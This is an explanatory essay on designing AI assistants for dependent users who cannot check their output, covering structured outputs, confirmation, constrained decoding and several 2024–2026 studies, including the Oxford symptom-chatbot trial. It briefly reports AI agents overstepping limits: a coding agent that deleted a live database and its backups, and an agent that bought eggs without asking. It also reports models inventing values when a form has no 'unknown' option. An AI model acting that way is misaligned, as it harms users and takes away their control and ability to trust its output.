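# Designing AI assistants for people who depend on them and cannot check them: structured outputs, confirmation and the limits of prose

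## Who the dependent user is and what changes in the design

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that takes instructions in ordinary language and returns an answer or carries out a task. Early assistants mostly produced text, which a person read before deciding what to do with it. Newer ones also send messages, fill in forms, delete files and make payments on the user's behalf, and researchers call an assistant that acts in this way an agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that mainstream design guidance still assumes a user who looks at each output and judges it. Many people who rely on an assistant every day cannot judge its outputs themselves.

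Ruth is an invented but ordinary example of a dependent user. She is 74, lives alone and has low vision. With a magnifier she can read a headline but not the small print on a gas bill. Each morning she holds her post in front of her phone's camera and an assistant reads it to her. The assistant also reorders her blood-pressure tablets when they run low and pays her bills from her bank account. Her daughter used to do these jobs but now lives abroad.

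### Not being able to check, and having to rely

Ruth cannot check what she hears. If the assistant reads out £48 when the bill is for £84, she hears the wrong figure in the same voice as a right one. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) describes a sales manager in a similar position, who wants a figure from the company database but cannot read the database query that produces it. The answer reaches her "as an assertion rather than as a working". An analyst can catch a bad query by reading it first. Wu argues that the manager gets little from a system that is right 85% of the time, because she cannot tell which answers are wrong.

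Ruth also has to rely on the assistant. The sales manager can still write to the analyst and wait two days, but if Ruth stops using the assistant for her tablets, she will run out of them. People who depend on a tool are not always unable to check it, and people who can't check it don't always depend on it. A tourist who asks the age of a cathedral has no easy way to check the answer, but nothing important depends on it. An accountant may depend on her software all day and still be able to audit it. A *non-expert dependent user* is someone who relies on an assistant for things that matter to her and cannot inspect its workings or easily check its output.

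Programmers make a useful contrast with Ruth, partly because so many of these tools were developed around them. When an assistant changes a programmer's code, he can read the changed lines, run tests, and restore yesterday's version with one command. These protections can fail. Wang and colleagues record a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and every backup in roughly nine seconds, and they conclude that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it. Programmers also approve changes without checking them carefully. Still, a programmer can act on the advice to look more carefully, while the same advice is close to useless for Ruth.

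*Overreliance* means accepting an assistant's output or action when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. The paper's example is a programmer who accepts insecure code although he has the expertise to reject it. The paper also distinguishes overreliance from overdependence, a long-run pattern in which a person hands over judgment and learning that she once exercised herself. The difference between trust and behaviour matters a good deal for Ruth, who may doubt the assistant and pay the bill anyway because she has no one else at home to read it. In that case, a warning that lowers her trust would worry her without changing what she does.

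### From a request to an answer or an action

An assistant is built around a *language model*, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set those numbers by having the program predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Each piece is called a *token* and is often a whole common word, but sometimes a fragment of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A spoken answer to Ruth takes perhaps a hundred such rounds. The letter she photographed influences every round, but the same basic loop produces both right and wrong amounts, and it has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the letter.

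The model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its *context window*. Everything meant to affect the next token has to fit inside, including the developer's instructions, Ruth's request that it never pay more than £200 without asking, the contents of this morning's post, and the conversation so far. When an assistant seems to remember last month, it is usually because software stored a note and put it back into the window. When a session grows too long, some systems replace its earlier part with a summary (*context compaction*), which can leave out an instruction.

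So far the model has only produced text. To act, it needs a *tool call*. The developer lists ordinary programs the assistant may use, such as one that pays a bill. The model generates a short text in a fixed format that names the program and fills in its inputs, such as the payee, amount and date. Software around the model reads that text, runs the program and adds the result to the context window. The cycle repeats until the model generates a final answer.

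Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, built a version of this for blind people who use screen readers, software that speaks the contents of a screen. Participants typed or spoke commands such as "insert a comment". At each step the model received the command, a screenshot and a machine-readable list of the buttons and menus on display. It then generated one structured action, which Microsoft's automation software carried out. The run ended when the model output "done". Over three weeks eight participants issued 1,258 commands, and GPT-5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, completed 52.5% of them.

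Some of the failures show that a user may learn little from the fact that a run has stopped. Asked to save a file as a PDF, the agent found the export menu and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. In an Excel task, it created the new sheet the user wanted but failed to generate "done" and kept creating sheets. A sighted person would notice either problem at a glance, but a blind or low-vision person has to search for it with the same screen reader whose limits made the agent attractive.

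### Giving the answer fixed parts

One response is to stop relying on *free prose*, an answer in ordinary running text. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth, "It's your gas bill, £84.20, and you can pay online." The sentence is fluent, but Ruth cannot tell from it that the assistant has left out the due date and a change to the supplier's bank details, which might be routine or might be fraud.

A *structured output* consists of named fields with fixed types. A *schema*, the written rule for those fields, might require a sender, an amount, a due date, an account number and a list of anything the assistant could not read. A missing date leaves an empty field, which software can turn into a sentence such as "I could not find a due date." Software can also check for Ruth that the amount is a number, that the date has not passed, and that the account number matches last month's. Wu similarly argues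 that a system handling database questions needs a structured record, rather than raw text passed from turn to turn, so that it can test whether the question is complete, what is missing if it is not, and whether its parts contradict one another.

A value can match its field's type and still be wrong, though. If the correct amount is £84, a number field will also accept £48. And if a schema requires a due date and has no allowed value for "not stated", the model can comply only by supplying a date, even when the source gives none. Developers can enforce a schema during generation by blocking every token that would break it (*constrained decoding*). This guarantees the form of the answer, but it can make a bad schema worse because the model can no longer omit the date.

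### Asking before acting

The second idea is *confirmation*, in which the assistant states what it is about to do or answer and waits for the user to agree. It matters most before a *consequential action*, one that costs money, discloses information, binds the user or is hard to undo. A wrong payment has already done harm by the time Ruth hears of it, while a wrong sentence does harm only when someone acts on it. In one of the 695 public incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Asking him first would have prevented the purchase. The question fits easily into the tool-call cycle, because software outside the model runs the program and can refuse to run it until the user says yes.

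Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agent systems in *When Should Users Check?* and found that most ran the whole task without stopping. When a system did pause, it was usually because it lacked a password or card number, and the pause did not establish whether the work so far was right.

Asking has a price too, and the standard account of that price is older than language models. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that analysed incoming email and offered to create calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted an appointment, and then chose among doing nothing, asking, and going ahead. Each choice has one value if the user has the goal and another if she does not, so its expected utility is

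EU(choice) = *p* × u(choice, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(choice, not wanted)

and the system takes the choice with the highest result. Applied to Ruth's gas bill, with invented values between 0 and 1, the inputs might look like this:

| Choice | Ruth wants this payment | Ruth does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Ask | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Pay | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Setting the expected utilities equal in pairs gives two thresholds. Below about 15% the assistant should leave the bill alone, above about 95% it should pay, and in between it should ask. If the bank would refund a mistaken payment after one phone call, the utility of that mistake rises from 0.00 to 0.70, the upper threshold drops to 80%, and the assistant asks Ruth fewer questions. This is the formal reason to ask more often about actions that are hard to undo.

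The calculation also shows that a confirmation is only about as useful as the user's ability to judge what it presents, a weakness that is hard to see in Horvitz's own example. LookOut displayed its guess on a calendar that the user could see and edit, so her answer carried information. Suppose Ruth hears only "Shall I pay the gas bill?" and says yes to half of the payments she would refuse if she knew the details. The value of asking when she does not want the payment falls from 0.90 to roughly 0.45. Asking is then the best choice only between 50% and 90%, and across much of the range where a good question would have helped, leaving the bill unpaid is better.

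The method has two further problems with current systems. It needs a decent estimate of *p*, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models do not reliably express their uncertainty. It also treats one decision at a time, as Zhou and colleagues object, while an agent's task may run to thirty dependent steps. One of Horvitz's twelve principles, to do less but do it correctly when unsure, still carries over easily. LookOut opened the relevant week of the calendar when it could not identify the day. Ruth's assistant could prepare a payment and leave it unsent.

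Approval steps also fail in practice. Wang and colleagues list four ways: the agent skips the step, nobody built one for the operation that mattered, the agent inherits the authority of the person the step was supposed to involve, or the person comes to approve without looking. The last failure follows from *habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times. This is the most serious objection to confirmation as a general remedy. A design that asks Ruth to confirm everything may protect her only for the first week.

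### Designing for the hundredth use

The third idea is that trust changes with use, and the design has to allow for the change. If an assistant reads Ruth's post correctly for three months, she learns to stop asking it to repeat the amount. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) reports something like this among users of an application that describes images to blind and low-vision people. Users whose trust had grown began to inspect medical records with it. The finding does not imply that the application had become better at medical records.

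Research on aircraft and industrial control encountered this problem decades ago. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define *misuse* as overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and *disuse* as neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. They use *abuse* for automating a function without regard to what is left for the human to do, which is the designer's or manager's fault. How well people monitor automation depends on factors including their workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its status indicators are. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give an example of misuse in which a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected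 automated controllers and lost the benefit.

Disuse deserves as much attention as misuse. Some of the blind participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues did not let the agent handle banking, passwords or personal documents, and some gave up on whole types of task after repeated failures. This caution is sensible, but it also means they go without help where it would be most useful.

The assistant changes over time too. Wang and colleagues describe behaviour that drifts as a system accumulates history, and permissions that remain after they are needed. If Ruth grants access to her bank account for one gas bill in March, that access may still be open in November. A design for long-term use would make the access expire or ask her about it again. It would also tell her when a change to the assistant means that her past experience is no longer a guide to how it behaves.

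### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on these ideas comes from trials with members of the public, technical experiments, interviews and diaries, laboratory studies of confirmation, and accounts of particular systems and incidents, which support different kinds of claims. Wu explains the design of his former employer's database assistant in detail but chose to leave out accuracy and adoption figures. Wang and colleagues' collection shows that certain failures happen, but they warn that it cannot show how often, because it includes only publicly reported cases. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people and then tested their method with 48 people who supervised agents through set tasks. The test measured time and preference over a session but did not examine habits over a year.

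Few of the studies recruited dependent users. The older automation research mostly concerned trained operators with a fixed machine and a defined job. The study by Kodandaram and colleagues comes closest to Ruth's situation, because its participants did real tasks on their own computers over three weeks. But all eight relied mainly on screen readers, and none had low vision.

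## The Oxford trial: members of the public ask chatbots about symptoms

Like Ruth, someone with a new symptom often has to decide what to do without being able to tell a sound explanation from a fluent wrong one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps in this situation. Between August and October 2024, the team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them invented medical problems. It randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot or whatever sources they would normally use at home. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

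### Ten invented patients

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin in everyday life, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario gave the symptoms, some facts about the patient's life and a medical history, along with irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised the texts until they agreed which of five courses of action was best: self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists.

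For each scenario, participants answered which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. To be correct, the service had to match the doctors' choice. The answer about conditions was correct if it included at least one condition on the merged list, so naming more conditions gave participants more chances to be right.

Three groups used a language model through an ordinary chat window. One had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers chose for its large number of users. Another had Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, and the third had Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. These participants had to consult the model at least once per scenario and could send as many messages as they liked. In the control group, most people used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.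 Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers, and no participant did more than two scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to each model, 60 times per scenario.

### Results with and without people

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
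| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than the chatbot users | no significant difference from the chatbot users |

Chatbot users chose the right course of action at most 44.2% of the time. That figure does not include the control group, and the models on their own averaged 56.3%.

People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one. The control group's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If the chatbot users were right at most 34.5% of the time, the control group was right at most about 48% of the time. Control participants were also better at naming the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones on the doctors' lists. None of the three chatbot groups differed reliably from the control group in choosing what to do. Across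 all groups, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall in identifying conditions, from about 95% to under 34.5%, is the most striking result, but patients need to know what to do more than they need the name of their illness. Even on their own, the models were weak at recommending what to do. Someone who followed their advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten, so better communication could have closed only part of the gap.

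In a survey after the two scenarios, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though using it had not improved their decisions. This suggests that people's satisfaction with a medical assistant is a poor guide to whether it helped them.

### Where the information went missing

When the models received a whole scenario, they almost always named a relevant condition. When participants described the scenario in their own words, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. Many participants then left that condition out of their final answer. Comparing these rates with the final scores suggests that this happened in roughly a third of conversations, or more.

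Participants did only slightly better than random choice at picking out the correct conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three can point towards gallstones. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left little room for other explanations. Doctors interview patients because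 patients do not always know which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model replied correctly at first, then added wrong information after the participant gave more detail. In two others, it expanded on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One participant received part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, advice to call Triple Zero, Australia's emergency line. A British reader would probably notice that error, but a missing diagnosis is much harder to notice.

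Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some information and later using it to test the conditions the model had suggested. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it to the right conclusion. Lay users can therefore catch some errors, though 30 conversations are too few to show how often they do.

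### One headache, two answers

One of the scenarios describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and needs emergency care.

Two participants asked GPT-4o about this scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice, to seek emergency care.

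Only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The scenario included that detail, but the other participant did not pass it on. A single question about how the headache began would have brought it out.

The model's advice should have been better even without the missing detail. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which the doctors had listed as relevant to this scenario, and a dark room is the wrong advice for that too. Two conversations also don't prove that the missing detail caused the difference, because the model chooses tokens partly at random and can reply differently to the same message.

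Each participant saw only one reply, so the one who was told to lie down had no sign that a slightly fuller description might lead to the opposite advice. The design ideas in the previous section are meant to address this problem. A structured record with a field for how the pain began would have shown that the field was empty. A confirmation step could have repeated the symptoms back and noted that this detail was missing. The trial tested neither design.

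### How far the result carries

All three chatbots answered in free prose in a chat window, so the trial shows that chat failed with these models and these participants, but it cannot show that a structured interface would have succeeded. The tests without participants came closest to a structured format, because the models had to pick one of the five courses of action. The researchers put that question in a separate prompt because, in early testing, the models followed the multiple-choice format less well when they also had to name conditions. Fixed answer options in health triage therefore need to be tested separately.

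The participants also differed from dependent users in ways that could push the results in either direction. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's illness and felt none of its pain or fear. A real patient knows how her headache began and does not have to find that fact in a page of text, but she may be too frightened to describe it well. Ruth would also have to listen to several possible conditions and remember them, where a sighted participant could scroll back. The control condition has also changed since the trial ran in 2024, when search engines still made limited use of AI-written summaries.

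The models tested in the trial are now old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they doubt that higher scores will necessarily help real users. Their data support this doubt. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from a widely used set of medical exam questions and compared each model's score with the results of the people using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

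Simulated patients were also a poor guide to how the real participants performed. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, better than the real people on both counts. The simulated patients' results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about what to do. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship with those of the human participants. A developer who tested an assistant for Ruth only on simulated users would learn little about how well she could use it.

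Some later models still have difficulty choosing the right level of urgency, even without a person in the conversation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since superseded, was right on 59.8% of one set of 112 prompts. It correctly placed 27 of 28 cases in one triage category but only 8 of 28 in another. This figure can't be compared with the 56.3% from Oxford to measure progress, because the cases are psychiatric and the scale is different.

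### When the chatbot conducts the interview

If patients leave out symptoms because they do not know which ones matter, a chatbot could ask for them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *SymptomAI*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, told only to keep to health topics, so the user led the conversation. Two others worked through the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the problem began, where it is and what makes it worse. One asked every question, and the other could skip those that did not apply. The last two chose their own questions. One of them offered possible diagnoses throughout, and the other only at the end.

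The researchers later asked participants whether a clinician had diagnosed them, and 1,228 said yes. For 517 of them, doctors judged whether the diagnosis matched any of the five on the chatbot's list. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by 27.57% on average. The versions with standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit seems to have come from asking for more information, and a fixed list of questions did not clearly add to it.

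This supports adding some structure to what an assistant collects from a user, but it doesn't show whether users can make good use of the answer. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses. They did not measure what participants concluded from the list or whether they then sought the right care. In the Oxford trial, participants often failed to carry a correct suggestion into their final answer, and a list of five possibilities gives users more to choose from.

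The study also reports that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians. The clinicians had only the transcripts and could not question or examine the patients, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary appointments. The participants themselves reported the correct diagnoses, and everyone on the research team worked for Google.

### Chat against a screen of charts

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested whether another interface does better than chat. They gave 134 industrial managers the same simulated factory data, either through a chatbot built on GPT-4o or through a dashboard of charts and tables that they could filter and search. Everyone did three tasks, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption. The later, harder tasks required them to combine more pieces of information. The accuracy scores below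 run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit.

| Task | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3 | 85.7 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 86.6 | 82.7 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47.0 | 50.2 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

On the easy task, the managers were clearly faster with the chatbot. They also scored higher with it, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that difference is significant. The results section gives a margin of error that excludes zero, while the discussion describes the difference as not significant. On the medium and hard tasks, neither interface had a reliable advantage in speed or accuracy. The managers also reported less mental effort with the chatbot, though the difference shrank as the tasks became harder.

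One result suggests that chat may suit non-experts better than a dashboard. Among the managers who rated their own data skills lowest, chatbot users scored 12.4 points higher than dashboard users. No such gap appeared among the other managers. The finding is tentative because the researchers' planned comparison between the most and least skilled groups did not reach significance. It is still plausible, since a chart is structured but someone who cannot read it may do better with a sentence.

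The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answer alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its answer with another analytical tool. That condition is reasonable for a manager who has other software, but Ruth usually has no second tool, and checking without sight is slow even when she does.

A smaller experiment by the same group shows more clearly that people can prefer chat without wanting to depend on it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use both a chatbot and a commercial dashboard. Twelve rated the chatbot more useful, and two rated the dashboard more useful. Fifteen said they would choose the chatbot when speed mattered, and three said they would choose the dashboard. When they needed to be confident in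 the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone.

The interviews help to explain the split. One participant felt more confident when they could see the raw data. Others doubted the chatbot's answers and repeated questions to see whether the answers changed, which used up some of the time the chatbot had saved. People also got lost in the dashboard, could not return to an earlier view, or had to copy figures down by hand. Accuracy clearly differed on only one of the four tasks, where the chatbot did better.

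Eighteen of the 20 participants had studied computer science, and the larger experiment was run with managers who make decisions about production, logistics or strategy. Both groups could see the screen and had some idea of what a plausible answer looked like. The results are evidence against replacing chat with a display for everyone. They better support a design that answers simple requests directly and keeps the underlying facts available in a form the particular user can inspect.

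### Letting the user set the level

An interface can also add a control to the chat. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, put a slider beside each answer, with five positions from simple to complex language. Sixteen people used it to explore unfamiliar scientific topics and also tried an ordinary chat window. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility. In the ordinary chat, seven typed instructions about how simple or detailed they wanted the answer.

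The slider depended on the model producing five distinct versions, which it did not always do. Ten of the 16 participants wanted the levels to differ more. The researchers then had several models write five versions of answers to 98 scientific questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at adjusting technical vocabulary, but the proportion of unfamiliar words rose at every step for only 46% of the questions. Length changed much more consistently, so someone who moved the slider towards "simple" could expect a shorter answer but not always easier words.

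A control like this might suit Ruth, who could ask for a plainer version of a letter without having to explain what confused her. But most of the participants had research or technical backgrounds, and the test measured whether they liked the control, not whether it helped them understand the answers or make better decisions. An unreliable control is also risky for a dependent user, because she cannot compare the versions to see whether the simpler one has left out something important.

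### Hearing the answer

Ruth hears her assistant, so the sound of its voice might affect how readily she believes it. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested this in a German-language online experiment with 81 people. Participants read a short description of a patient, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, in either a humanlike voice with breaths and hesitations or a flat, mechanical one, and chose again.

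Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The voice had no detectable effect on how often they changed it, although they rated the humanlike voice as warmer and more trustworthy. Giving Ruth's assistant a more robotic voice probably would not make her much more careful.

The researchers interpret the pattern partly as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits existing beliefs. The gap between 45.7% and 1.2% is weak evidence of this, because hardly anyone has a reason to abandon a diagnosis that a second source has supported. The confidence ratings are more informative. Agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09 on average. That average combines people who kept their diagnosis and became somewhat less sure of it with people who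 switched and were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

Either response can be harmful when the recommendation is wrong. Someone who had the right idea may give it up, and someone who had the wrong idea may stop looking for another explanation. The second danger also arose in the Oxford conversations in which people asked whether their symptoms might just be stress. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues suggest that a symptom checker should present alternatives and ask users why their first guess might be wrong. They did not test this, and people in the Oxford trial were already poor at choosing among the alternatives they were given.

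The experiment cannot measure how often spoken advice leads people to make mistakes. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, had no medical expert validate the cases, and did not score any diagnosis as correct. Participants judged an invented patient, and 85% of them were under 35. Older people who are worried about their own symptoms may respond differently.

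## How a schema constrains what a model can say

A schema can show that a detail is missing, such as the sudden onset of the headache that one participant in the Oxford trial left out. It can also lead a model to make the detail up, depending largely on which values the developer allows.

OpenAI released Structured Outputs for developers in August 2024. Its earlier "JSON mode" guaranteed valid JSON, a common text format that pairs each value with a field name, but not the right fields. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a new version of GPT-4o scored 93% on a test of matching complicated schemas after training alone, and 100% with constrained decoding. That model is long out of date, but the method is still in use. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes an equivalent for current Claude models, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same constraint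 on the inputs of a tool call, such as one that places an order.

### A schema for Ruth's tablets

Suppose Ruth holds a nearly empty box of blood-pressure tablets in front of her phone and asks for more. A schema for the reorder might have six fields.

| Field | Values the model may output |
|---|---|
| Drug | one of the medicines on Ruth's repeat prescription, or "not clear" |
| Dose | "5 mg", "10 mg" or "not stated" |
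| Quantity | a whole number, or null |
| Pharmacy | one of the two pharmacies Ruth uses, or "not stated" |
| Price | an amount in pounds including delivery, or null |
| Unknown | a list of anything the assistant could not read or find, which may have no items |

In JSON, null marks an empty value. The model has to output all six fields, but it does not have to supply a fact for each one. In OpenAI's example for meeting notes, every task must have a due-date field, which can be null if the notes give no date.

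### One step of constrained decoding

Constrained decoding adds a filter between the model's probabilities and the software's choice of a token.

1. Before the model starts, software converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules for which pieces of text may follow which. One rule here is that only the three listed values may follow the opening quotation mark of the dose field.
2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
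3. The software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2.

The allowed set changes all the time. An opening curly bracket is valid at the start of the output, for instance, but not halfway through a field's name. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, give the general formula for step 4. For an allowed token it comes to

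new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose the label on Ruth's box is smudged and the model is about to fill in the dose field. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each answer counts as one token.

| Next token | No schema | Schema with "not stated" | Schema without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 mg | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
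| not stated | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| unclear | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| see label | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.50 without the schema, so the schema doubles each one's probability. In the third, the total is 0.40, so "5 mg" rises from 30% to 75%, although the label is no easier to read. Without a schema, the model had a 60% chance of not naming a strength, but a schema that omits "not stated" forces it to name one.

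In the second column, "unclear" and "see label" mean much the same as "not stated", but blocking them spreads their probability over all three permitted answers, with most going to "5 mg", rather than moving it all to "not stated". The model therefore needs to see the permitted wording before it starts, and Anthropic's system automatically adds a description of the format to the developer's instructions. Lee and colleagues did not test constrained decoding without such a description, because the output was incoherent.

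The filter also works one token at a time, without checking where each choice will lead. If Ruth takes her medicine as a liquid, the model might be about to write "5 ml". The token "5" is allowed, but after it the grammar permits only "mg", so the order comes out as "5 mg". More elaborate methods approximate sampling from whole outputs that satisfy the grammar, because doing it exactly takes too much computation.

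### Correct form and false content

Constrained decoding guarantees that the dose field exists and holds one of three values, but not that the value matches the box. OpenAI warned in 2024 that a model could still make mistakes inside the fields. A wrong but valid answer can also be harder to catch than a garbled one, because the pharmacy's software will accept it.

Even with a schema, the output may not have the required form. It can break off when it reaches a length limit, and a model that refuses a request on safety grounds may return a refusal instead of the fields. Anthropic also warns that a value from an allowed list may come back with different capitalization. Software that places orders for Ruth should not submit an incomplete reorder.

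A list of allowed values, which programmers call an *enum*, keeps the model from inventing a value, so it cannot send Ruth's order to a pharmacy that does not exist. But if she has just changed pharmacies and the new one is not on the list, the model can only choose a wrong one unless the list includes "not stated". Some requests match no field in the schema, and a system can decline those outright (*structural abstention*).

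Range checks usually belong outside the grammar. Anthropic's system does not support minimum or maximum values for numbers, so 2,800 tablets is as valid as 28. Ordinary code can compare the number with Ruth's last order before the new order reaches the pharmacy. This check would catch 2,800 but might miss 56.

Developers also have a practical reason to leave out empty values. Each optional field makes the grammar larger, and Anthropic limits a request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as a number or null. It advises developers who reach the limits to make fields required where possible, and to have the model fill in a default where a reasonable one always exists. A default may be fine for the language of a letter, but it is dangerous for the dose of a blood-pressure tablet. Adding "not stated" to a field's list of text values allows for a missing value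 without counting towards either limit, because the field stays required and has only one type.

### When a form has no place for "unknown"

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when a question has no answer. In one set of trials, thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post, given its numbers of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. Usman varied only the answer format, which was either prose, fields that could hold "insufficient evidence" or null, or required fields with no such option. Any specific description of the replies counted as an invention.

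| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with an "unknown" option | Invented with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, is the clearest case. In prose, it almost always reported that it had no replies to go on, but it always made up a reaction when the form had no option for saying so. It never made one up when the form included an "unknown" option.

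The other rows support a weaker conclusion. Most of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already invented reactions in prose, so the form cannot be the main cause. The "unknown" option hardly helped them. Usman repeated the test on five of these models with constrained decoding, which made the option available exactly where they needed it. In about 200 trials, none of them used it for the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. Claude Haiku's figure is 0% because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, an honest response that an ordinary program would treat as a crash.

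A second test shows that the most dangerous fields are those that accept only values from a closed list. Usman gave GPT-5.5 customer-support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. The model had to choose the customer's mood from a list, and it invented one in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated". It also had to provide a quotation from the customer, in a field that accepted any text, and in all 20 trials it wrote that no quotation was available. It could not add such a remark to the mood field, which accepted only the values on the list.

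Telling the model not to guess was a poor substitute for changing the schema. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer people's feelings cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the schema had required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though this part of the study used only ten trials per model. The study has one author and used invented documents in two subject areas, neither of them medical. Usman also ran the commercial models through coding tools that may have added hidden instructions.

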